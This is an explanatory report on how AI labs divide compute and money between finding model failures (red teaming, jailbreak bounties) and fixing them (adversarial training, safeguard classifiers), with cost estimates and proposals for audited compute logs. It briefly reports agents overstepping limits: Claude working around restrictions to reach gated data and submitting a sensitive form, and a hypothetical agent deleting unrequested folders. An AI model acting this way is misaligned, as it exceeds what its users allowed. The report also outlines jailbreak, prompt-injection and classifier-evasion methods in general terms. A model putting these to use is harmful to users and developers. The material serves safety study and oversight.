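# How AI labs divide compute between finding model failures and fixing them

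## What do finding and fixing failures mean in model development?

Companies that build large AI models spend money and computing power finding and fixing the ways those models go wrong. They find failures by hiring people to attack a model before release, using other models to write thousands of attacks, and offering prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. They fix failures by training the model further, adding filters that block forbidden requests, or limiting what the model may do without a person's approval. Both kinds of work use the same staff and chips, so a developer has to decide how much of each to do. Engineers often measure the computing resources used, called *compute*, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The work also takes people's time and prize money, and it causes delay.

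### How a model reaches its users

Developing a language model starts with *pre-training*, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other data through a network. Each time, the network's *weights*, the strengths of its internal connections, change slightly, until it has learned general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. *Post-training* makes it usable, largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which people or programs score the model's answers and the training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied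 with the results. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it.

### The terms

A **failure** is an output or action that breaks the developer's own rules for the model, whether or not an attacker provoked it. Examples include a chatbot writing a scam message for a user who tricked it and a coding agent deleting a folder nobody asked it to touch. **Discovery** is all the work of finding and confirming failures, such as a week of testing by hired testers. **Repair** is all the work of stopping a failure once it is found, such as retraining the chatbot on scam requests or removing the agent's permission to delete.

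The best-known way to find failures is **red teaming**, in which developers deliberately attack their own system, using people or models. A developer might pay a fraud investigator to spend a week trying to get its chatbot to write scams. Definitions vary slightly. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines red teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, includes acting on the results as the last of four stages, but insists that red teaming is not in itself a mitigation. The narrower definition, which covers testing but not repair, is more useful for counting the compute used for finding and fixing failures separately.

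A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to help with a request it was trained to refuse, such as a forbidden request placed inside a story. A **universal jailbreak** is a single technique that works on many forbidden requests. For example, the same story framing might get a model to write scam messages, malware, and forged documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that it considers universal jailbreaks the most likely to enable real-world harm.

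**Prompt injection** is text that overrides instructions of higher authority, either planted in material the model reads or sent by a user. For example, an assistant sorting someone's email might open a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox, and obey it. NIST calls this form indirect. Its victim is usually the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In the direct form, a user might type something that makes a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's instructions about discounts.

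The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack works. These two rates can differ greatly for the same model and attack. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each scenario, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working. The rate per attempt is 1%, but the rate per scenario is about 63%, because the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99^100.

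One way to fix failures is **adversarial training**, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, for example by presenting thousands of fraud requests disguised as fiction and rewarding refusals. Another is to add a **safeguard classifier**, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content without changing the original model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

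**Overhead** is the extra compute a safeguard uses, as a percentage of the compute used by the model it protects. Anthropic reports an overhead of 23.7% for its first-generation classifiers, so every 100 GPU-hours spent answering questions required nearly 24 more for screening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor with an overhead of about 1%, partly because its first check reuses computations the main model has already done.

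Two more terms help describe how far to trust a fix. A **held-out test** uses cases, scenarios or attack types that the developer kept out of training. If a lab trains a model on a set of English attacks and then tests it on the same set, the model may score well only because it memorised them. Testing it on Bengali attacks that were not in the training would give better evidence. An **adaptive attacker** studies a particular defence and designs attacks against it. Anthropic's testers attacked the first-generation classifiers this way. One classifier read only the model's answers, so the testers got the model to disguise them. Anthropic then replaced it with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation.

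### One jailbreak in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a lab is six weeks from releasing a chat model that must refuse to help with fraud, and a contractor finds that the model will write a convincing scam message when asked for it as a scene in a play. Finding this failure took the contractor's time and the GPU-hours used to run the model during her attempts. If an outsider had reported it through a bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards for reported flaws, the lab would have paid a reward instead.

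Attacking a model can take less than half of the labour of testing it. Ofcom estimated that a team of 12 would need 143 person-days for a hypothetical exercise in which a social media service tests a chatbot for content about eating disorders. Running the attacks would take 55 of those days, preparation 43, and analysis and reporting 45. Ofcom left out compute, which it considered too small to matter for most services. That is reasonable for its example, which involves 10,000 prompts and a handful of chips, but would be badly wrong for a lab that trains its own attack models.

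One bad answer doesn't confirm a failure, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The lab therefore replays the request, say 200 times, and gets the scam message in 60 of them, an attack success rate of 30% per attempt. It also tries the play on other forbidden subjects to see whether the jailbreak is universal. Someone must then decide whether the output breaks a rule. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), call this a key challenge, because testers also find behaviour that no existing policy covers. For example, testers of OpenAI's speaking model GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice. The replays use GPU-hours and the judging takes experts' time. Ahmad and colleagues expect judges to need more knowledge as models take on harder subjects.

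A lab can choose among fixes that need different amounts of compute. Adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, takes almost no compute. Training the model on a few thousand disguised fraud requests uses GPU-hours and probably causes delay, since a changed model needs fresh testing. A classifier that screens for scam messages adds computation to every query and will block some harmless requests by mistake. Labs combine these methods. Anthropic's June 2026 model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat product, and left the change in training to future releases.

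Experts told Ofcom that firms can be so eager to launch that they skip fixing failures entirely. One expert thought a firm was less likely to act on a failure that takes more than 20 exchanges to provoke.

If the lab does make the repair, it has to retest. It replays the original request, variations of it and held-out attacks, and checks that a real playwright can still get a scene about a con man. Retesting takes GPU-hours and expert time and adds further delay, so it is tempting to cut it short. Ofcom cites a cautionary example from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In 2023, five months after OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, NewsGuard found that their chatbots produced false narratives to the same degree as before.

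After release, the lab watches for the jailbreak to return in the old form or a new one. A classifier screens live traffic, staff review what it flags, users send in complaints, and the bounty stays open. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid-response options for new jailbreaks as protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Monitoring takes expert hours and prize money. It also adds computing overhead to every query, so the total keeps growing as long as the model is in use.

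### Three ways to divide the spending

Arguments about what labs spend on safety often confuse three different divisions. The most public one is between safety work and capability work, which aims to make models more powerful. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated the companies' staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error compared with spending on capability. Her complaint is about the size of the safety budget, which a lab could double without changing the balance between finding and fixing failures.

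Labs find and fix failures both before and after release, so dividing spending into finding and fixing is different from dividing it into before and after release. Ahmad and colleagues describe testers working on early versions with no safeguards, on versions with some or all of them, and on the live product. Findings from an early version may be obsolete by release. Tests of the live product cover every defence, but they come after users have had access. The release date is an even less useful dividing line for AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and use, and that tests before deployment are a poor guide on their own to how agents will behave in operation.

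This report examines how labs divide their effort on failures between learning about them and stopping them, regardless of when the work happens. Ofcom made the same distinction when it left new safeguards out of its figure of 143 person-days, because it considered them a consequence of the exercise rather than part of it.

### Where the line blurs, and how to count

In practice, finding and fixing failures overlap, because a lab can use a successful attack both as evidence that the model fails and as a training example for fixing it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives both evaluating models and training them to be safer as reasons to automate the search for model mistakes.

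The way compute is counted can therefore change whether finding or fixing failures appears to use more of it. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 GPU-hours to generate and judge attacks, then 500 to train its model to resist them. Counted by activity, finding uses twice as much compute as fixing. But if the first 100 GPU-hours were enough to establish the failure and the other 900 went to mass-producing training examples, a count by purpose assigns 100 GPU-hours to finding and 1,400 to fixing, a ratio of 1 to 14.

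From here on, this report classifies compute by activity, because outsiders can sometimes learn what a lab did with its compute but seldom learn why. Generating and judging attacks counts as discovery, while changing weights or adding safeguards counts as repair. Some of the results are awkward, since retesting counts as discovery even though only the repair made it necessary, and attacks that a lab generates purely as training data inflate the discovery total. Monitoring that a lab installs against a known failure counts as repair even though it will occasionally detect a new failure, but confirming that new failure counts as discovery.

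Some training runs use the same compute to find and fix failures. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) trains a single language model as both attacker and defender. The model turns a request into an attack and then responds to it, while a verifier scores the exchange. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a related method, run at the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs. Any percentage split of such a run would be a guess, so this report counts all of its compute as joint.

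## What have the labs disclosed about their spending?

AI labs publish little about what they spend on finding and fixing failures. The most specific figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute during one week in July. Other disclosures give hours of testing, numbers of test sessions or total compute bills. Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of spending, though none is a budget for finding or fixing failures.

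### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much of its R&D is done by AI systems and how well it oversees its AI agents. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company tracks compute partly because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

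Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the estimate but doesn't list the projects that counted as safety, and the share depends heavily on which ones did. Training a model to resist jailbreaks, testing it for dangerous knowledge of biology and studying how its internal computations work could all qualify, though the last may neither find nor fix a failure. Many post-training runs also teach several things at once. If a run teaches a model both to write better code and to refuse to write malware, someone has to decide how much of it was safety work.

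The 6% figure is also a share of R&D compute only. Classifiers that screen customers' messages run while the model is serving customers, so the figure probably excludes much of Anthropic's spending on fixing failures.

A single week is a small sample, and this one may have been unusual. It ended four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so testing before the release could have pushed the safety share up. A large training run could also have pushed it down. For example, if safety work uses 6 of the 100 units of compute that R&D uses each week, and a new training run raises the total to 150, the safety share falls to 4% even though safety work still uses 6 units.

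Anthropic cautioned that the share doesn't directly measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The point is fair, since a researcher who spends a week reading transcripts uses almost no compute, though it also suits a company reporting a small share. Anthropic produced the figure itself, but it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one.

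IT之家 also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents in August 2026, and that a real-time system blocked about one action in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month. A separate system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers see the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000. A lab that keeps such counts could probably also report how much compute it uses to block known kinds of dangerous action, which is fixing, and to confirm new failures in flagged transcripts, which is finding.

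### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

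Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, its value would have been limited because the 20% applied only to the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, capacity grows ninefold in two years, and 20% of the original amount is about 2.2% of the new total. A pledge of a fixed share of each year's compute would have grown with the company's capacity.

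The pledge isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6% because it covered research on controlling future systems, much of which would neither find nor fix failures in current models, and because its base was all the compute OpenAI had secured, not just the R&D portion. It is also unrelated to the 20% overhead that OpenAI has reported for monitoring. The pledge shows why a promise about compute needs published usage figures. Without them, outsiders learned about the shortfall from departing staff and anonymous sources.

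### Testing effort in system cards

Labs disclose information about testing mostly in system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Labs report effort in different units, and some give no quantity. The OpenAI and Google documents in this table date from 2025, and both companies have released newer models since.

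| Document | Testing effort reported | What the figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | A behavioural audit of 3,200 sessions | The compute and staff time behind each session |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) | More than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers and experts | Work by OpenAI's own staff, and automated attacks |
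| Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Red teaming by specialist teams, with no quantity | Hours, testers and compute |

OpenAI's figure is the easiest to convert into a cost. It averages about 22 hours per tester, or roughly three working days. Ofcom estimated that its hypothetical exercise would take 143 person-days, or 1,144 hours at eight hours a day, so OpenAI's total is about eight times as large. If OpenAI counted only the time testers spent attacking the model, though, its total should be compared with the 55 days (440 hours) that Ofcom allowed for running attacks, and is about 20 times as large. At an assumed $100 an hour, Ofcom's exercise would cost about $114,000 in labour and OpenAI's testing about $900,000.

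These totals are not a reliable way to rank labs. Red teaming can involve one person checking a handful of harms or a large team covering many, as Ofcom points out, and testers change their prompts to suit the model. Benchmark tests are easier to compare because every model gets the same prompts. An hour of testing also covers less output when a model produces video or audio, which takes longer to analyse. A lab that reports 9,000 hours may have tested more thoroughly than one that reports 3,000, or its model may have been harder to test.

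Labs also discover some failures without dedicated red teaming. In October 2026 Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action it had seen Claude take during evaluations and internal use. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Some of the compute that exposed these failures was being used for ordinary work, so it would be hard to classify as discovery compute even with good records.

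### A rough estimate in dollars

Anthropic's total compute bill became much clearer when the company filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that went to R&D, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. The ten main takeaways that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) don't include a safety budget, though he does complain that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

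Spending has risen quickly since. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The July week falls in that quarter, so the two figures can be combined:

safety compute = total compute spending × R&D share × safety share of R&D

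The R&D share is an assumption. "Most" means more than half, and if everything that didn't serve customers was R&D, the share would be above two-thirds. A middle value of 60% gives $10 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = $360 million for the quarter, or about $28 million a week. This is an illustration, not a figure Anthropic has reported. The next table varies the R&D share. It also varies the safety share, because one week in July may not represent the quarter.

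| R&D share of spending | If safety is 3% of R&D | If safety is 6% | If safety is 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $150 million | $300 million | $450 million |
| 60% | $180 million | $360 million | $540 million |
| 70% | $210 million | $420 million | $630 million |

The total spending figure adds to the uncertainty. If Anthropic's compute bill had grown steadily at fourfold a year, the prospectus figure of $8.9 billion for the first half would imply about $7.4 billion for the third quarter, well short of the $10 billion for "compute and infrastructure". Either growth sped up or the $10 billion includes items that the prospectus figure doesn't. Using $7.4 billion instead would lower the central estimate from $360 million to about $266 million.

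Some of the bill also pays for chips that Anthropic may be unable to redirect to research such as red teaming. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Amazon and other cloud companies sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and that Anthropic pays for the computing capacity involved. A developer may lack operational control over such capacity.

Even an exact figure for safety compute would reveal little about how labs divide it between finding failures and fixing them. Suppose 20% to 80% of safety compute goes to finding or fixing failures, with the rest going to other research, and finding them takes 20% to 80% of that share. Finding failures would then account for 4% to 64% of the $360 million, or $14 million to $230 million. The 20% to 80% ranges are guesses, but no published figure narrows them much.

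Including the repair work done while serving customers widens the range again. If 30% of the $10 billion went to serving customers and classifiers screened all of it, the 1% overhead of Anthropic's newer classifiers would cost about $30 million a quarter. The 23.7% overhead of the first generation would cost about $575 million, more than the central estimate for all safety R&D. Classifiers may cover only part of the traffic in practice, but the choice of safeguard could still affect repair spending more than any plausible error in the 6%.

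Human testing appears to cost far less. The $900,000 assumed for OpenAI's external testing of GPT-5 is 0.25% of $360 million, though it excludes rewards to outsiders who report flaws. The two figures come from different companies and years, so only their orders of magnitude can be compared. Still, they suggest that the testing hours reported in system cards, the most visible measure of discovery, account for only a small part of what labs spend on safety.

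The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI, which doesn't appear to have published what share of its compute currently goes to safety. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. Each percentage point of that is $500 million.

### Whether any lab separates finding from fixing

No lab appears to have published how it divides spending between finding failures and fixing them. Anthropic's 6% figure covers all safety work. System cards report hours or sessions for some discovery work but usually describe repairs without numbers. OpenAI's GPT-Red run combined work on attack and defence, so it doesn't provide a split either.

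A lab could use existing task records to help estimate how it divides compute between finding failures and fixing them. To measure AI's role in its research, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail, IT之家 reports. It then used Claude to study how people and AI carried out the tasks. A lab could similarly classify each safety task by whether it found a failure or fixed one, but it would also need to link those tasks to the compute they used.

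### How workload logs could make a split auditable

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen suggest that AI companies log every job they run on their chips, classify the jobs, publish the totals and have an outside auditor check them. They want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that goes to making models more capable, so they divide R&D into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work rather than into finding and fixing failures. Most of the records they ask for would also help measure the split between finding and fixing.

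Each entry in the log would give the GPU-hours a job used. For an R&D job such as a training run, the company would also record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets, with pointers to any other jobs it started. For internal use of a model, which would include most automated red teaming, the entry would also show which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results fed into training. The entry for a monitoring job would also include a pointer to the work it monitors.

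The pointers would help with attacks that serve as both evidence and training data. An auditor could trace the dataset listed for a training run to the jobs that generated the attacks, and see when the lab confirmed the failure. They could then report the split by activity and by purpose, so outsiders wouldn't have to guess which way the lab had counted.

GPU-hours also need converting to a common unit, because chips differ in speed. If a red team uses old chips half as fast as those used for training, 1,000 of its GPU-hours equal 500 of the training team's. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so that an auditor could catch a lab that overstated the speed of its older chips.

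They suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would remove most of the doubt about whether one July week was typical. Each disclosure would include an error estimate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. Large false entries would be hard to hide from such a sample. If a mislabelled project used 5% of the non-capabilities compute, the chance of picking it at least once in 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. For a project using 1%, the chance is 26%, although repeated disclosures would raise it.

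### Where the labels could go wrong

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways to defeat an audit of this kind. A company can mislead the auditors about how it uses the compute they see, or it can use compute they don't see. Both would also work against an audit of the split between finding and fixing. This table applies the activity-based definitions of discovery and repair to the kinds of jobs a lab might log, and gives one way a lab could misapply each label.

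| Logged job | Correct label | How a lab could distort it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated attacks on a model before release | Discovery | Include tests of general ability and call them red teaming |
| Training on successful attacks | Repair | Add a few refusal examples to a general training run and count the whole run |
| A classifier screening for known forbidden requests | Repair | Count it as discovery because it occasionally catches something new |
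| Replaying attacks on a retrained model | Discovery | Leave it inside the training job |
| Training an attacker and a defender together | Joint | Assign it to whichever side looks underfunded |

Work done outside the lab is harder to track. A lab could hire a contractor that uses its own chips to generate attacks, and that compute wouldn't be counted in the lab's discovery total. Dean and Larsen list external compute and mislabelled capabilities work among the loopholes that worry them most, and note that people can exploit these loopholes without explicit deception. They want each company to state that it isn't using them. Some customers and internal users also have agreements under which the company doesn't retain their text. The log would have no transcript of that use, so an auditor could count the GPU-hours but couldn't read what the model was doing.

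A more basic problem is that the proposed definition of capabilities work would include much of the work of fixing failures. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield likewise prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little, so that companies can't escape a limit by renaming their projects. That makes sense for slowing AI development, but not for measuring the split between finding and fixing. For example, training a coding agent to stop deleting folders nobody asked it to touch fixes a failure and also makes the agent more useful, so it might well count as capabilities work, while the red teaming that found the problem would not. A lab that spent equally on both would then appear to do far more finding than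 fixing. An audit of the split would need a separate label for repair, whatever its effect on capabilities.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough for companies with a strong incentive to cheat, and that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than safety work's share in the dollar estimate above, which is 3.6% of the total (6% of a 60% R&D share). Such an audit could detect whether a lab had moved a third of its compute away from capabilities, but it might miss a doubling of red teaming. To verify the smaller split, auditors would probably have to check safety jobs individually. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

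Publishing the figures would matter more if false ones had legal consequences. Dean and Larsen propose that companies first disclose them in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial filings or under direct regulation. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves to avoid signing something untrue.

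AI companies may soon have outside auditors for other reasons. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards required workload logs with separate labels for discovery and repair, the auditors could check how much compute went to each.

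## What do bug bounties pay, and what do the prices show?

AI labs publish little about their budgets for finding model failures, but they advertise what they will pay outsiders to find them. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and by July 2026 OpenAI was offering $50,000. These prices don't reliably show how hard a model is to break, because a prize can go unclaimed for reasons unrelated to the model.

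### How a jailbreak bounty works

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) is typical. It covered one model, GPT-5, and one kind of failure, universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous information about biology or chemistry. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and vetted new applicants, who had to send a track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and messages.

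Testers had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first to do so would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. A tester who spent 100 hours without any success would earn nothing, whereas a hired red teamer would be paid for that time.

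Requiring vetting and secrecy helps keep dangerous answers from spreading, but it reduces the number of participants and hides the results. A fixed set of questions lets the lab judge every claim by the same standard, but a jailbreak that works on nine questions out of ten misses the main prize even though it could be very useful to an attacker.

### OpenAI's price for a biology jailbreak

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks for the user. The terms in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) were nearly identical to those of the GPT-5 bounty that followed a few weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the test to five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a standing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the prize.

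| Opened | Model | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | 5 for GPT-5.5, not stated for GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

OpenAI kept the prize at $25,000 for three rounds, but the April 2026 round tested jailbreaks on five questions instead of ten. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would pass a ten-question test 11% of the time and a five-question test 33% of the time, so it would be about three times as likely to win. However, the new questions may have been harder.

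The increase to $50,000 doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become harder to break either. OpenAI had offered $25,000 for breaking GPT-5.5 since April, and the increase applied to that same model as well as to GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave no reason for the increase and may have wanted more applicants. It doesn't appear to have published whether anyone won an earlier round, and the testers can't say because of their non-disclosure agreements.

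### Anthropic's two exercises

Anthropic has published much more about its early results. Its bounties run through HackerOne, which manages such programmes for many clients. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the $15,000 offer for breaking unreleased safeguards.

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Testers had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared their answers with those from a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high. Most testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

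*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper on these first-generation classifiers, estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually quotes is therefore cautious, though the estimate could be too high because it relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When answers had to match the detail of the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a setup error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it.

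Anthropic still paid out $95,000, because rewards rose with the number of questions answered. That total, which includes almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about working hours, comes to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval.

Some of that money paid for information about the test rather than the classifiers. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were harmless or by drawing out very long answers that scored points for their length. The prototype was also too strict to release, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

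The public challenge of February 2025 used an improved version with far fewer refusals. Over a week, 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four individuals or teams passed all eight levels, all of them in the last two days.

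Anthropic judged that one of the four successful entrants had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The advertised prizes came to $30,000. Anthropic added $25,000 for the two entrants who hadn't qualified for them, bringing the total to $55,000.

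Anthropic estimates that testers spent about 3,700 hours. That seems plausible, since it averages 11 hours per person and about 44 seconds for each of the more than 300,000 chat interactions. The payout averages $14.86 an hour, or about $8 counting only the advertised prizes. These averages are a poor guide to what any one tester earned, because more than 330 people got nothing.

The two exercises together cost $150,000 in rewards. That is about 0.04% of the $360 million estimated earlier for a quarter of Anthropic's safety compute in 2026. Even ten times as much prize money would be only about 0.4%.

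Anthropic has since raised its bounty, offering up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new private bounty covering Claude Opus 4.

### Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks

Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's public bounty pays for flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March that also excludes jailbreaks but covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with suggested fixes.

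OpenAI requires such a hijacking to work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An injection that works one time in five wouldn't qualify, but if the attempts were independent, an attacker who planted it in ten emails would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025. It pays for attacks that affect other people, such as changing a victim's account. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by then. Google paid $12 million across all its bounties in 2024 alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the maximum as $30,000 rather than $20,000 because it includes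 bonuses. Microsoft also offered up to $30,000 in 2025, for security flaws in its Copilot assistants.

Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content, and prefers people to report them through its products. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from the potential for abuse, which often comes with a feature that Google wants to keep. Jailbreaks seem closer to the second kind, since they exploit a model's ability to follow unusual instructions, which also makes it useful.

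There may also be too many jailbreaks for a lab to pay for each one. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people compete for prizes by attacking models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest there in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents, and more than 60,000 got a model to break a rule. The prize pool was about $170,000, or less than $3 per success. A standing bounty of $1,000 per success would have cost more than $60 million. Paying only for universal jailbreaks keeps the number of payouts small.

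### Can a price measure security?

Stuart Schechter, in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), proposed measuring the strength of software by what it costs to find a new way to break it. A company could estimate that cost by offering a reward for a new break and raising it until someone claimed it. Finding a break presumably costs more than $25,000 if a reward of that size goes unclaimed, and less once someone claims it. Customers could then compare the rewards that it took to get rival products broken.

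The argument depends on capable people knowing about the offer and finding it worth their time. A tester has a financial reason to enter only if

chance of winning × prize > hours needed × value of an hour

If a tester values her time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 40 hours, entering costs her $4,000, so a $25,000 prize is worthwhile only if her chance of winning exceeds 16%. If ten equally good testers compete and only the first to succeed collects, each has at most a 10% chance, so entering loses money on average. At $50,000 the threshold falls to 8%, and all ten might enter. The $25,000 prize could therefore go unclaimed while a $50,000 prize is won within a week, even though the model is equally hard to break in both cases.

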